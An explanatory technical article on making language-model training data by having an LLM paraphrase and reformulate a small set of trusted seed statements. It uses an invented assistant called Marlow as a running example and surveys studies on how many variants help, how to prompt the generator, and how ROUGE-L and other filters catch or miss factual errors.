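# Expanding a few seed examples into training data with LLM-written variants, and filtering out the factual errors

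## What the method is and what it is used for

Expanding seed examples is a way to make training data for a language model when trusted data is scarce. A developer starts with a few texts that people have written or checked, asks a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind a chatbot) to restate them in many ways, and trains a model on the results. Restating the texts costs little, but the LLM makes mistakes, such as changing a date or adding a detail, and most developers won't read a large batch in full.

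Take a developer who has 200 checked statements about an assistant called Marlow: when it came out, what it cannot do, whom to tell about faults. Marlow does not exist, and every number about it here is an invention. One of the statements reads:

> Marlow came out on 3 March 2026, and users should report its faults to the support desk.

The developer asks a model for new versions and gets, among others, these four:

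| Text | What it is |
|---|---|
| Marlow's release date was 3 March 2026. Users who find a fault in it should tell the support desk. | Sound paraphrase |
| Where should users report a fault in Marlow, the assistant that came out on 3 March 2026? To the support desk. | Sound reformulation |
| Marlow came out on 3 May 2026. Its users should take any faults to the support desk. | Faulty: changed date |
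| Marlow came out on 3 March 2026. Users should report faults to the support desk, which answers within one working day. | Faulty: invented detail |

The developer's original statement is a *seed*, a trusted example that a person has usually written or checked. All four texts in the table are *variants*, texts that a model generates from a seed for use as training data. A *paraphrase* restates its seed in other words without adding or dropping any meaning. A *reformulation* puts the content into another form, such as a dialogue, a textbook passage or a question with its answer. A *faulty variant* contradicts its seed, adds a claim the seed does not support, or drops something it was meant to keep. Whether an omission is an error depends on what the developer asked for. For example, a question about fault reporting alone can leave out the release date. The model that writes the variants is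 the *generator*, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. They can be the same model. Generating 20 variants from each of the 200 seeds gives the Marlow developer 4,000 variants.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, make the same distinction between paraphrases and reformulations, and call the reformulations "auxiliary views". They had a model rewrite technical papers, court opinions and medical case reports as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum questions with answers. They also point out that people who reformulate an idea rarely just reword it, and will also compare it with its rivals or explain what it is good for. Such additions are useful in teaching but can be a problem in generated training data, because a new form leaves gaps that the model has to fill with details of its own. It can invent a customer to ask the question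 without saying anything about Marlow, but an invented reply time is a factual claim about the company.

### Training on text, and why a handful of examples is too few

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The Marlow seed above is roughly 22 tokens. If the other seeds and the variants are about as long, the 200 seeds total about 4,400 tokens and the 4,000 variants about 88,000.

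During training the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is the loss. For a single document of n tokens, the definition that Lee and colleagues give comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_{\theta}(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

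where θ stands for the weights and x with the subscript k is the k-th token of the document. The loss for a whole collection is the sum over its documents. Suppose that after "Marlow came out on 3" the model gives "March" a probability of 0.05. That token then adds about 3.0 to the loss (minus the natural logarithm of 0.05). If training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so "May" in a faulty variant pulls on the weights in the same way as "March" in a sound one.

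Pretraining is the first and largest run of this process, over an enormous body of text. *Continued pretraining* trains the resulting model in the same way on new documents. *Fine-tuning* usually means training on examples of a task, each a prompt paired with the response the model should give. These terms are used loosely, though. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, uses "synthetic document fine-tuning" for nearly the same thing that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calls "midtraining". In both, the researchers train a base model on generated documents that have no chat format.

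The number of examples needed depends on what the model has to learn. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation by Yang (2026), describes a competitive reasoning model made by fine-tuning on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Yang argues that nobody could learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the ability must have been in the model since pretraining, and the fine-tuning only drew it out.

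No existing model contains Marlow's release date, so the student has to learn it from the new text, and a small collection works badly for this. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings and settings. Yang argues that specialised material lacks this variety, which makes learning from it inefficient. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about manuals and technical documents, where a fact seldom appears twice. Repeating the same 200 sentences during training doesn't add variety, and it invites *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training set instead of learning something it can apply elsewhere. An overfitted student might complete "Marlow came out on" correctly and still fail when a user asks whether Marlow existed in January 2026.

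*CPU-ARC* (2026) describes a few thousand real requests to a model as too few for reliable fine-tuning and aims to expand the set tenfold.

### Restating and inventing

Developers use the same machinery, a prompt with seeds in it and a generator that writes more text, for two different jobs.

One use of the method is to restate known content. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, needed training data on political and social opinions but had a limited number of survey questions, with only 200 in the set on party politics. They had each question they trained on rewritten into 25 versions with the same meaning. Every version keeps the same answer, so the rewriting must not change the meaning. If a rewrite turned "should the government do more" into "should the government do less", the old answer would express the opposite opinion. Anyone can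 catch this error by comparing the rewrite with the original.

The other job is to invent new tasks in the style of the seeds. *Self-Instruct* (2023), the best-known case, started with 175 human-written tasks and used a model to write about 52,000 new instructions and then answer them. The new answers could not be checked against a seed, so the filters tested novelty and format. One of them rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. An expert who read a sample of 200 from the finished data found only 54% valid in every part. When the job is to restate the seeds, the filter should instead reject variants that stray from their seed in meaning.

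The possible checks depend on whether the model restates a seed or invents a new example. A restated variant can always be compared with its seed. An invented one needs some other reference, and whether one exists depends on the subject. *It's All Training* (2026) describes making arithmetic problems by changing the numbers in about 3,000 templates and calculating the correct answer to each new problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), one model writes questions to which a rule in a written constitution applies, another model answers them, and a filter checks the answers against the constitution and keeps those that are consistent with it. For an open question on history or medicine, the only available reference may be another model's opinion.

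Some projects mix the two. In *CPU-ARC*, the generator had to copy each request's instructions word for word and invent a new problem to go inside them. The same model then wrote the answers. A program can check the copied instructions exactly. The parser that collected the new requests discarded any that were shorter than ten characters or contained stray reasoning, but neither test checks whether the answers are right. EntiGraph, introduced in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), is harder to classify. A model lists the entities in a source text (for a linear algebra textbook, these might be "vector" and "linear space") and then writes about how some of them relate. The instruction ties the writing to the source, but *It's All Training* warns that the result can contain claims that aren't in the source.

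The Marlow developer is restating the seeds. If the developer had asked for new questions instead, the generator might have written one about whether Marlow can open spreadsheets and answered it confidently. If none of the 200 seeds covers spreadsheets, comparing the answer with the seeds would not show whether it is right.

### Agreement with the seed, and truth

A variant can agree with its seed and still be false. Suppose Marlow came out on 5 March, but somebody mistyped the date in the seed as 3 March. All 20 variants could repeat the wrong date and pass every comparison with the seed. A variant can also be true by luck, as the one with the invented detail would be if the support desk does answer within one working day. That variant is still faulty, because the developer has nothing to support the claim.

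Researchers sometimes deliberately separate agreement with the seeds from factual accuracy. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a model expanded each invented fact into 200 to 300 short documents per language, such as blog posts, news items and advertisements. The documents were supposed to agree with the invented facts, and the student model was scored on whether its answers did too. A high score on such a test is evidence that the student learned its seeds, whether or not they are true.

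If a seed is true and a variant neither adds to it nor contradicts it, the variant is also true. The developer therefore has to check only the 200 seeds for truth, using release records and the people who run the support desk, and can check the 4,000 variants just against their seeds. Kutasov and colleagues set a similar limit when they had a model write documents about the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They told the model not to include any factual detail about the world that wasn't in the constitution, even if it was true.

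### What developers use it for

The oldest use described here is producing instruction data, which pairs prompts with responses to teach a model to do what a user asks, as in *Self-Instruct*. Another is teaching new facts. *SPA* (2026) describes the aim as having a model answer questions about a small specialised collection of documents without being given them. A third is training on values, and Anthropic states that Claude uses its constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data for future versions. Developers also train models on documentation about the models themselves. The seeds in *It's All Training* include 130 added documents, some of which are such documentation. Marlow's 200 statements belong to this group if the student is to serve as Marlow.

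Training can make a seed about the model's values or behaviour true or false, which it cannot do to a release date. "Marlow never guesses at a dosage" is accurate only if the trained model does not guess. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who pick trading ships according to a charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet in conversation the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally. A developer with behavioural seeds therefore has to test whether the student acts on them, as well as whether it recites them correctly.

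### The steps in order

1. **Choose the seeds.** Someone checks each of the 200 Marlow statements for truth, since a mistake here can spread to 20 variants at once.
2. **Generate.** The generator writes 20 variants of each seed. The rewriting prompt in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) is typical: it asks for a version distinct from the original and tells the model to leave names, locations and terminology intact.
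3. **Filter.** A *verifier*, which is a program or a model, accepts or rejects each of the 4,000 variants.
4. **Audit.** People, or a procedure the developer already trusts, compare a random sample of variants with their seeds. The audit gives the developer an estimate of how many faulty variants the filter let through.
5. **Train.** The student trains on the variants that remain, by continued pretraining if they are documents or by fine-tuning if they are prompts with responses.
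6. **Test.** The developer asks the student questions it did not meet in training and compares the score with that of the untrained model. The answer key should come from the seeds. If it came from the variants, a student that had learned "3 May" from a faulty batch could get full marks for saying so.

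## When variants help, and how many to make

The Marlow developer could skip the generator and show the student each seed 20 times. Copies are free and contain no new errors, so variants are worth making only if the student learns more from them than from repetition. The student usually does, but the gain ranges from very large to zero, depending on the student, the training run and the kind of variant.

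### Reciting a fact and using it

Repetition can teach the student to recite a sentence without teaching it to use the fact. The student learns to produce the answer after the words that precede it in the sentence, and a user's question contains almost none of those words.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how far apart the two skills can be. They trained small Qwen3 models on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on each fact repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 different examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and scenes where the fact had some consequence.

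The researchers then asked new questions and graded each answer twice. Strict grading required the right answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the relevant fact but didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The reply "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes only the lenient grading. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often state a fact they could not use. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

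Training for longer on the repeated statements, up to 192 steps, did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions. Most of the benefit of the varied examples did not depend on their worked consequences, which resemble the test. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact, the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4.

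Varied examples also helped the model retain earlier facts. After learning 20 facts one after another by repetition, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% when it learned from varied examples. In a follow-up, teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how the model had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect. If a developer later adds one new statement about Marlow and trains the student by repeating it, the student could therefore become less accurate on the other 200.

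### The biography experiments

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning taught the models the question format, but they could only have learned the test answers from the biographies.

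With a single biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and more than a thousand passes over the data did not solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%. Rewording alone gave 41%, and shuffling the same sentences five times gave 70%, so in this experiment changing the order helped more than changing the words.

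To find where a model stored a fact, Allen-Zhu and Li gave it a biography and trained a simple classifier to read the person's details from the model's internal state at several points in the text. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only at the word right before the employer's name, and its accuracy earlier in the text was about 2%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text (born on this date, in this city, studied at this university) instead of to the person. It therefore couldn't retrieve the employer from a question that contains only the name, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" The models did better on birth dates, correctly answering 33% of the questions about them, which fits this explanation because birth dates always came straight after the name.

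In the models that had seen five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier could identify nearly every detail right after the name. Shuffling removes the other cues because the name always comes first, while details such as the birth date and employer change order. If every variant of the Marlow seed gives the release date first and the support desk second, the student may learn to produce "support desk" after a date. Some variants should therefore swap the two halves, and some should include only one.

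Allen-Zhu and Li also reached a high score with only one biography per person. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of saving them for afterwards, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy.

These models were trained only on biographies. A modern student model has already been trained on text about many products and release dates, including many questions about them, so a jump from 10% to 97% is unlikely. Experiments on pretrained models have found much smaller gains.

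### Paraphrases compared with reformulations

Lee and colleagues tested harder material on pretrained models. They collected 36 documents (12 computer science papers, 12 US appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports) that appeared after the training data for OLMo-2, a family of open models, had been gathered. They checked that none of the documents was in that data. Then they continued the training of OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on four different sets of text:

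- the original documents, repeated
- the originals and nine paraphrases of each
- the originals, the nine paraphrases, and reformulations as blogs, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages
- the reformulations alone

Each set contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding reformulations meant showing the originals less often. The researchers inserted this text into 100 consecutive training steps and filled the rest of each step with general text.

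The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model in a run that resumed its original pretraining. The test had 4,515 questions about facts stated in the documents and 322 that required inference from them.

| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
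| Originals, paraphrases and reformulations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Reformulations alone | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made no real difference here, since it scored only 0.4 points lower on inferences, or about one question. Reformulations added roughly 3 to 5 points on stated facts and 7 to 9 on inferences. The gain on stated facts is more surprising, since the answers were phrases from the originals and these models saw the originals less. Lee and colleagues checked whether the reformulations simply contained the answers, and found 33% of the phrases that the factual questions asked for, compared with 60% in the paraphrases and 70% in the originals. Still, the best score on stated facts was only 42.3%, so the models had not learned to use most of what was in the documents.

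In one task, completing a sentence about a stated fact with the document's exact words, reformulations alone did worst of all the sets and the full mixture did best. A developer who needs the student to reproduce fixed wording, such as a safety warning, should keep the original document in the training data.

The form of the reformulation mattered little. Lee and colleagues tried blogs, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages separately and got similar results. The choice of generator also mattered less than one might expect. When they repeated the experiment with eleven generator configurations, the students scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on stated facts, against 37.7% for paraphrases. The scores rose with the amount of text the generator wrote, but had no relation to its size or how much it knew about the subject. A small generator may therefore be enough for a developer with a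 small budget, although the students' average scores reveal little about how many mistakes each generator made.

Model size did matter. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from reformulations, and paraphrases slightly harmed it. The advantage of reformulations appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with model size.

The effect of paraphrasing also depended on batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update. In small batches, repeating the original helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and its scores on inferences fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, the scores kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches contain more general text alongside each document, which also seems to delay overfitting. At a batch size of 256, repeating the original scored almost as well as paraphrasing on inferences, and better on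 stated facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

Lee and colleagues use this to explain a disagreement between earlier studies. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that paraphrasing made models learn facts less well, used a batch size of 2,048. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the huge benefit, used 96. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on small-batch tests with only six documents. The biography models also trained on no general text, so the difference may come from the amount of general text, with batch size only a proxy for it. Either way, repetition works worst and paraphrases help most when a developer fine-tunes a student on 88,000 tokens about Marlow and nothing else.

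### Gains that disappeared at scale

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes an attempt to use variants in full-scale pretraining. The team started with encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to one of its own factual tests. In short training runs, it compared repeating those pages, which scored 59.5%, with training on several mixtures of text made from them.

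| Training mixture | Change from repeated texts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs | +0.1 |
| Rewrites | +2.3 |
| Repeated texts and questions | +3.2 |
| Repeated texts and rewrites | +4.6 |
| Repeated texts, questions and rewrites | +6.9 |

The rewrites could depart quite far from the original texts. In one, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists when Peter I founded Saint Petersburg. Every mixture did better when it kept the originals, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, where reformulations alone did well. The tests may explain some of the difference, since picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it. When Lee's models had to produce a phrase themselves, the mixture that included the originals did better there too.

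Several other methods also did well in small experiments. Their gains stopped being statistically significant when Yandex combined them, used the training configuration it intended for the real model, or scaled up. It kept rewrites that put a fact in a new context, changes of style, and question-and-answer pairs. (The last of these caused a problem with answer formats, described in "How surviving errors affect the trained model".)

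In a short experiment at Yandex, the new data raised the score on a harder factual test by about 6 points. When Yandex mixed its factual pages and their variants into a much larger body of text for long runs, the expected gains did not appear, and some long runs scored below shorter ones. The team attributed this to dilution, since each useful fact now made up a smaller share of what the model read. More passes over the data did not help, but making variants for a much wider range of pages, about 30% of the factual web collection, raised the score by about 3 points in a short run. A long run gained about 5 points, but it also used better selection of source pages, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the variants.

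A developer who fine-tunes a student model on Marlow alone doesn't need to worry about dilution, but would if the 4,000 variants went into a pretraining run of billions of tokens. In both cases, a pilot is informative only if it resembles the final run.

### Statements and requests

A model can learn a fact well and still fail to retrieve it when the request has an unfamiliar form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", using invented countries. The models completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. But Pythia-410M, the main model they studied, never produced the right answer when the prompt was written as a list item, "- Capital of X:", even after training four times as long.

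They then varied how the facts appeared in training. The model saw some facts in five forms, including a question, a short dialogue and a command, and saw the rest only as statements. They tested it on 300 of the statement-only facts, asking for them in the list form, which was absent from the training data.

| Share of facts shown in several request forms | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|
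| 0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 38.1% |
| 20% | 74.4% |

When the researchers used ordinary paraphrases for the 5%, all of them still statements, accuracy was 0.3%.

So the model can learn how to respond to a request from one set of facts and apply this to another. In a related experiment the practice came first, on different countries, and it worked somewhat even when every capital in it was wrong. Accuracy on the list form was then 63.9%, against 97.7% with correct capitals. The researchers also confirmed that the model had the missing facts all along. When they replaced its internal state at the end of the list request with its state at the end of "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%.

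Paraphrases may still be useful. The 5% comparison tested whether paraphrasing some facts helps the student retrieve *others*, and did not measure the benefit to the paraphrased facts themselves. The comparison also helps to explain the biography results. Reworded statements were enough there because the later fine-tuning included questions about half of the people.

The effect is also probably weaker in a student that has already seen many kinds of request. Jang and colleagues note that larger models and instruction tuning may change the effect, and another of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 60.3% on the list form without any practice. But requests are still worth including as a precaution because they add little expense. For Marlow, 5% would be only 10 of the 200 seeds, and a developer already paying for 20 variants of every seed can easily make a few of them questions.

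### Choosing the kind and number

The experiments favour a mixture of the original seed, paraphrases that change the order as well as the words, reformulations, and questions with answers. Their results are much less consistent on how many variants to make.

| Work | What the variants restate | Versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | An invented person's biography | 5 |
| Lee and colleagues | A paper, court opinion or case report | 9 paraphrases, plus reformulations |
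| Yandex, for mathematics | A web page | 19 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | A single fact | 24 |
| Liu and colleagues | A survey question | 25 |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | A single fact, in each language | 200–300 |

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, also arrived at around 20 versions, using 117 news articles and Llama-2-7B. They remark that one or two versions should be enough to learn a small piece of information, and treat the need for 20 as a sign that training is inefficient. Prompts that asked for different styles, or for questions and answers, worked better than repeatedly asking for a paraphrase.

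The counts in the table are hard to compare because the items differ in size. Lee's documents average nearly 6,000 tokens each, and the reformulations of each one total almost eight times that. The 200 to 300 texts in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* average about 20 tokens, close to the length of a Marlow seed. That team knew of the finding that five versions were enough but used more to imitate how facts appear in natural text, so its count is not evidence that a student needs hundreds of variants.

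The number of variants is separate from the number of exposures, which is how many times the fact appears in training in any wording. In the same work, accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, for small models trained from scratch. Reaching 1,000 exposures with 200 to 300 texts means showing each text three to five times. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) held exposures at 100 per fact and changed only the number of sentence templates. Using many templates beat using one, but the advantage shrank as the models grew. This probably differs from Lee's finding that larger models gain more because the variants were different. A template only rewords a simple fact, while Lee's growing advantage came from reformulations of complicated documents.

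Some developers will not need variants. All 200 Marlow seeds come to about 4,400 tokens, which is short enough to include in the prompt with every question. When O'Neill and colleagues gave an untrained model the relevant fact this way, it scored 91% under lenient grading. Abonizio and colleagues found that automatically looking up the best-matching article worked almost as well as supplying the correct one. Looking up short chunks of articles did much worse, though, and lookup often harmed performance on unrelated tests more than training did. Developers can also train without variants by using the method of Pulivarthi and colleagues, which replaces random input tokens during training but still has the model predict the original next token. This consistently beat ordinary continued pretraining in their tests. It needs no generator, and the student is never trained to predict an invented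 date.

A developer who does want variants can settle the number with a test. The comparison has to use equal amounts of text, since 20 variants of a seed will nearly always beat a single reading of it, and that could be due to the extra training alone. For Marlow, with the same invented numbers as before, each of these training sets would contain about 88,000 tokens:

- the 200 seeds, each shown 20 times
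- 5 variants of each seed, each shown 4 times
- 20 paraphrases of each seed, each shown once
- a mixture of the seeds, paraphrases, reformulations and questions, cut to the same total length

The developer trains one student on each set, using the batch size and share of general text planned for the real run, and repeats each run a few times to see how much the scores vary by chance. The test questions should take forms that the training data does not use, and some should require an inference. Grading should be strict, so that a student asked whether Marlow existed in January 2026 gets no credit for only reciting the release date.

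If the paraphrases do no better than the repeated seeds, the developer can drop them and skip checking them. If 5 variants do as well as 20, 5 is the better choice, because the generator could make a mistake in each additional variant.

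## Generating the variants step by step

Once a developer has decided on 20 variants per seed, the program has to get 20 different texts from the generator. *Self-Instruct* set a pattern that several later projects adopted, but it was designed to invent new tasks, so the developer needs to adapt it to restate facts about Marlow.

### The Self-Instruct procedure

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the 175 starting tasks. Each task has an instruction and one *instance*, a worked example with an output and, if the task needs one, an input. "Sort the given list" needs a list as its input, while an instruction to write an email turning down a job may need no input. Twenty-five of the tasks are classification tasks, where the output is one of a few fixed labels, such as whether an email is a promotion.

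The generator was GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. The program therefore gave it unfinished lists to complete, and repeated these steps:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and number them as a list. GPT-3 carries on from number 9. The program cuts it off at number 16, so one call produces at most seven new instructions.
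2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, after showing it 31 instructions with the right answer to that question.
3. Have GPT-3 write one or more instances for the instruction.
4. Discard instructions and instances that fail the filters.
5. Add the rest to the pool, where later prompts can draw on them.

The program checks whether each task is a classification task because GPT-3 had to write those instances in a different order. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote the input and then the output, but this gave lopsided data for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences, so nearly every answer was the same. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels for classification tasks first and then write an input to fit each one. This order would not work for a task like turning down a job by email,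 because its possible outputs can't be listed.

The Marlow developer could have the same problem with yes-or-no questions. The seeds are true statements, so the generator will probably write mostly questions whose answer is yes ("Did Marlow come out in March 2026?"). The developer can avoid this by choosing the answer before generating each question, yes for half of them and no for the other half.

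The filters in step 4 reject a new instruction if it scores 0.7 or higher for similarity with any instruction already in the pool, if it is too long or too short, or if it contains a word such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could handle only text. They also discard instances that duplicate one another, have an output that repeats the input, or have the same input as another instance but a different output. This last test is worth keeping for Marlow because it is the only one that comes near to checking correctness. If two variants ask the same question and give different dates, at least one is wrong.

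The final collection had 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them for classification tasks, and 82,439 instances. Generating it cost about $600. At OpenAI's December 2022 price of $0.02 per thousand tokens, that paid for about 30 million tokens. Based on the average lengths the researchers report, the finished data contains about 3 million words, or 4 million tokens. Most of the money therefore went on prompt examples, which the program had to resend with every call, and on text that the filters discarded.

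### What ROUGE-L measures

The similarity score in the filter is ROUGE-L. It depends on the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. Suppose the existing text has m words, the new text has n, and their longest common subsequence has L. Then L/m is the share of the existing text that the new one repeats (recall), and L/n is the share of the new text that matches the existing one (precision). With equal weight on both, ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean:

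$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{L}{n} \cdot \frac{L}{m}}{\frac{L}{n} + \frac{L}{m}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Suppose the pool already contains a seven-word sentence about Marlow, "The assistant was released in March 2026". The table shows how four new sentences would fare when compared with it.

| New sentence | L | ROUGE-L | Result | Month |
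|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant was released in May 2026 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.857 | Rejected | Wrong |
| This assistant was released in March 2026 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.857 | Rejected | Right |
| May 2026 is when the assistant came out | 2 | 4/15 = 0.267 | Accepted | Wrong |
| March 2026 is when the assistant came out | 2 | 4/15 = 0.267 | Accepted | Right |

The filter rejects the first sentence as a near copy. This happens to remove an error, but the filter also rejects a correct sentence for the same reason. Both freer rewrites pass with the same score. In the last one, "March 2026" and "the assistant" both match the original but appear in the opposite order, so only one of them counts. The 0.7 threshold filters for novelty, regardless of whether a sentence is true.

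*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the score to grade computer-written summaries against summaries written by people, with more overlap earning a higher grade. *Self-Instruct* counts overlap against a new task instead, which makes sense when inventing tasks because a near copy adds nothing.

For Marlow, a filter that rejects variants too close to their seed could do harm, because it would discard the most cautious paraphrases and keep the loosest, in which the generator had more chances to introduce errors. The similarity score is still useful for comparing variants of the same seed with each other. If "Marlow came out on 3 March 2026" appears four times among the 20, three copies can be removed.

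### Prompts that preserve the content

Restating a seed is simpler than inventing tasks. The prompt contains one seed instead of eight examples, and the classification test is unnecessary. Accepted variants should not go back into the pool, because a variant made from a faulty variant can inherit its error.

Most of the effort goes into wording the prompt. Pulivarthi and colleagues reproduce a set of rewriting prompts from earlier work by Oded Ovadia and colleagues. Each call combines general rules with an instruction for one style of rewriting, and produces a single rewrite. The generator must preserve the meaning, all the details and the approximate length of the original, add no outside information, and leave names, dates, numbers, places and quotations unchanged.

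The rewrites do not seem to have followed the rule about length. In one collection, which describes 24 invented companies, the source texts total 84,800 tokens, and the "10×" training set made from them totals 396,600. The cost estimates imply that this set contains the originals plus the rewrites. If each text had one rewrite in each of nine styles, the average rewrite was 41% as long as its source. The same calculation for two technical manuals gives 30% and 32%. Tighter wording could account for some of the shrinkage, but texts cut by more than half have probably lost facts too. A developer can catch this quickly by comparing the lengths of seeds and variants before reading any of them.

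Very short seeds have the opposite problem, because the same prompts ask for a "long" paraphrase. That is reasonable for a page about a company, but with Marlow's 22-token seed, a generator can only reach that length by repeating itself or making things up.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, controlled the form of the answer more tightly. They used 10,000 generated question-and-answer pairs to teach a model 100 facts that it had previously got wrong. In one prompt, they told the generator to choose one central fact and write a given number of questions and answers about that fact alone. The wording and length could vary, but the name that answers the question had to keep the same form. In a second prompt, they supplied supporting information, allowed fuller answers, and told the generator to copy a name or fact exactly if it was unsure about it.

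Fixing the form of names and dates lets a simple program search each variant for "3 March 2026" and keeps the generator from introducing ambiguity. If another Marlow seed mentioned 5 March and the generator wrote 5/3/2026, an American reader would take it for 3 May. The disadvantage is that the student sees only one form of each name and date. If users also call the support desk the "help desk", the developer can say so in a seed, where a person checks it, instead of letting the generator choose synonyms.

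Changing one named feature at a time makes faults easier to trace. Suppose the developer uses separate calls to ask for a version in simpler words, another in a different order and another as a question. If the simpler versions drop the release date, the developer can rewrite or abandon that one instruction. A prompt that just asks for 20 varied versions gives the developer no specific instruction to fix.

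A prompt for one of Marlow's variants might read:

> Turn the statement below into one question and its answer. The person asking has never used Marlow. You may leave out part of the statement, but do not change or add any fact, even one you know to be true. Write these exactly as shown: Marlow, 3 March 2026, support desk. If the statement does not contain enough information for a question and answer, reply UNSUITABLE. Otherwise, return only the question and answer.

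The option to decline comes from another prompt by Xu and colleagues, for placing a fact inside a realistic document such as an article or report. Without this option, a generator has to produce something even when the form doesn't suit the fact, and is likely to invent material. Documents are risky even with the option, because the same prompt asks for a text that nobody could tell from a real one and forbids blanks such as "[Name]".

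The prompts for EntiGraph, a method that writes about relations between entities in a text, give the generator even more freedom. In the version that Pulivarthi and colleagues reproduce, a program picks pairs and triples from the generator's list of entities. For each pair, the generator restates the whole text twice, emphasizing a different entity each time, and then discusses how the two interact. The number of possible prompts grows quickly, since n entities give n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For example, ten entities give 45 pairs and 120 triples.

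This suits a long document, whose items are connected. The Marlow seed has three obvious items (Marlow, 3 March 2026 and the support desk), which make three pairs. For one pair, the generator has to discuss how the support desk interacts with 3 March 2026. The seed contains nothing on this, and the prompts have no rule against adding facts, so the generator might well write that the desk opened on that day.

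### Nine styles and six constraints

The nine styles of rewriting that Pulivarthi and colleagues used fall into three groups:

- **Order:** shuffle the sentences, reverse them, or start from the middle and come back to the beginning.
- **Language:** replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, adjust the verb tenses, or simplify.
- **Emphasis:** summarise in detail, or bring out minor points that a reader might overlook.

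These styles are for documents with many sentences. The Marlow seed has only one sentence, so shuffling does nothing unless the generator first splits that sentence in two. A summary will either copy the seed or drop half of it. Changing the tense is a bad idea for a release date, because "Marlow was coming out on 3 March 2026" leaves open whether it came out. The developer could keep the synonym, structure and simplification styles, and combine several seeds into a paragraph when the order needs to vary.

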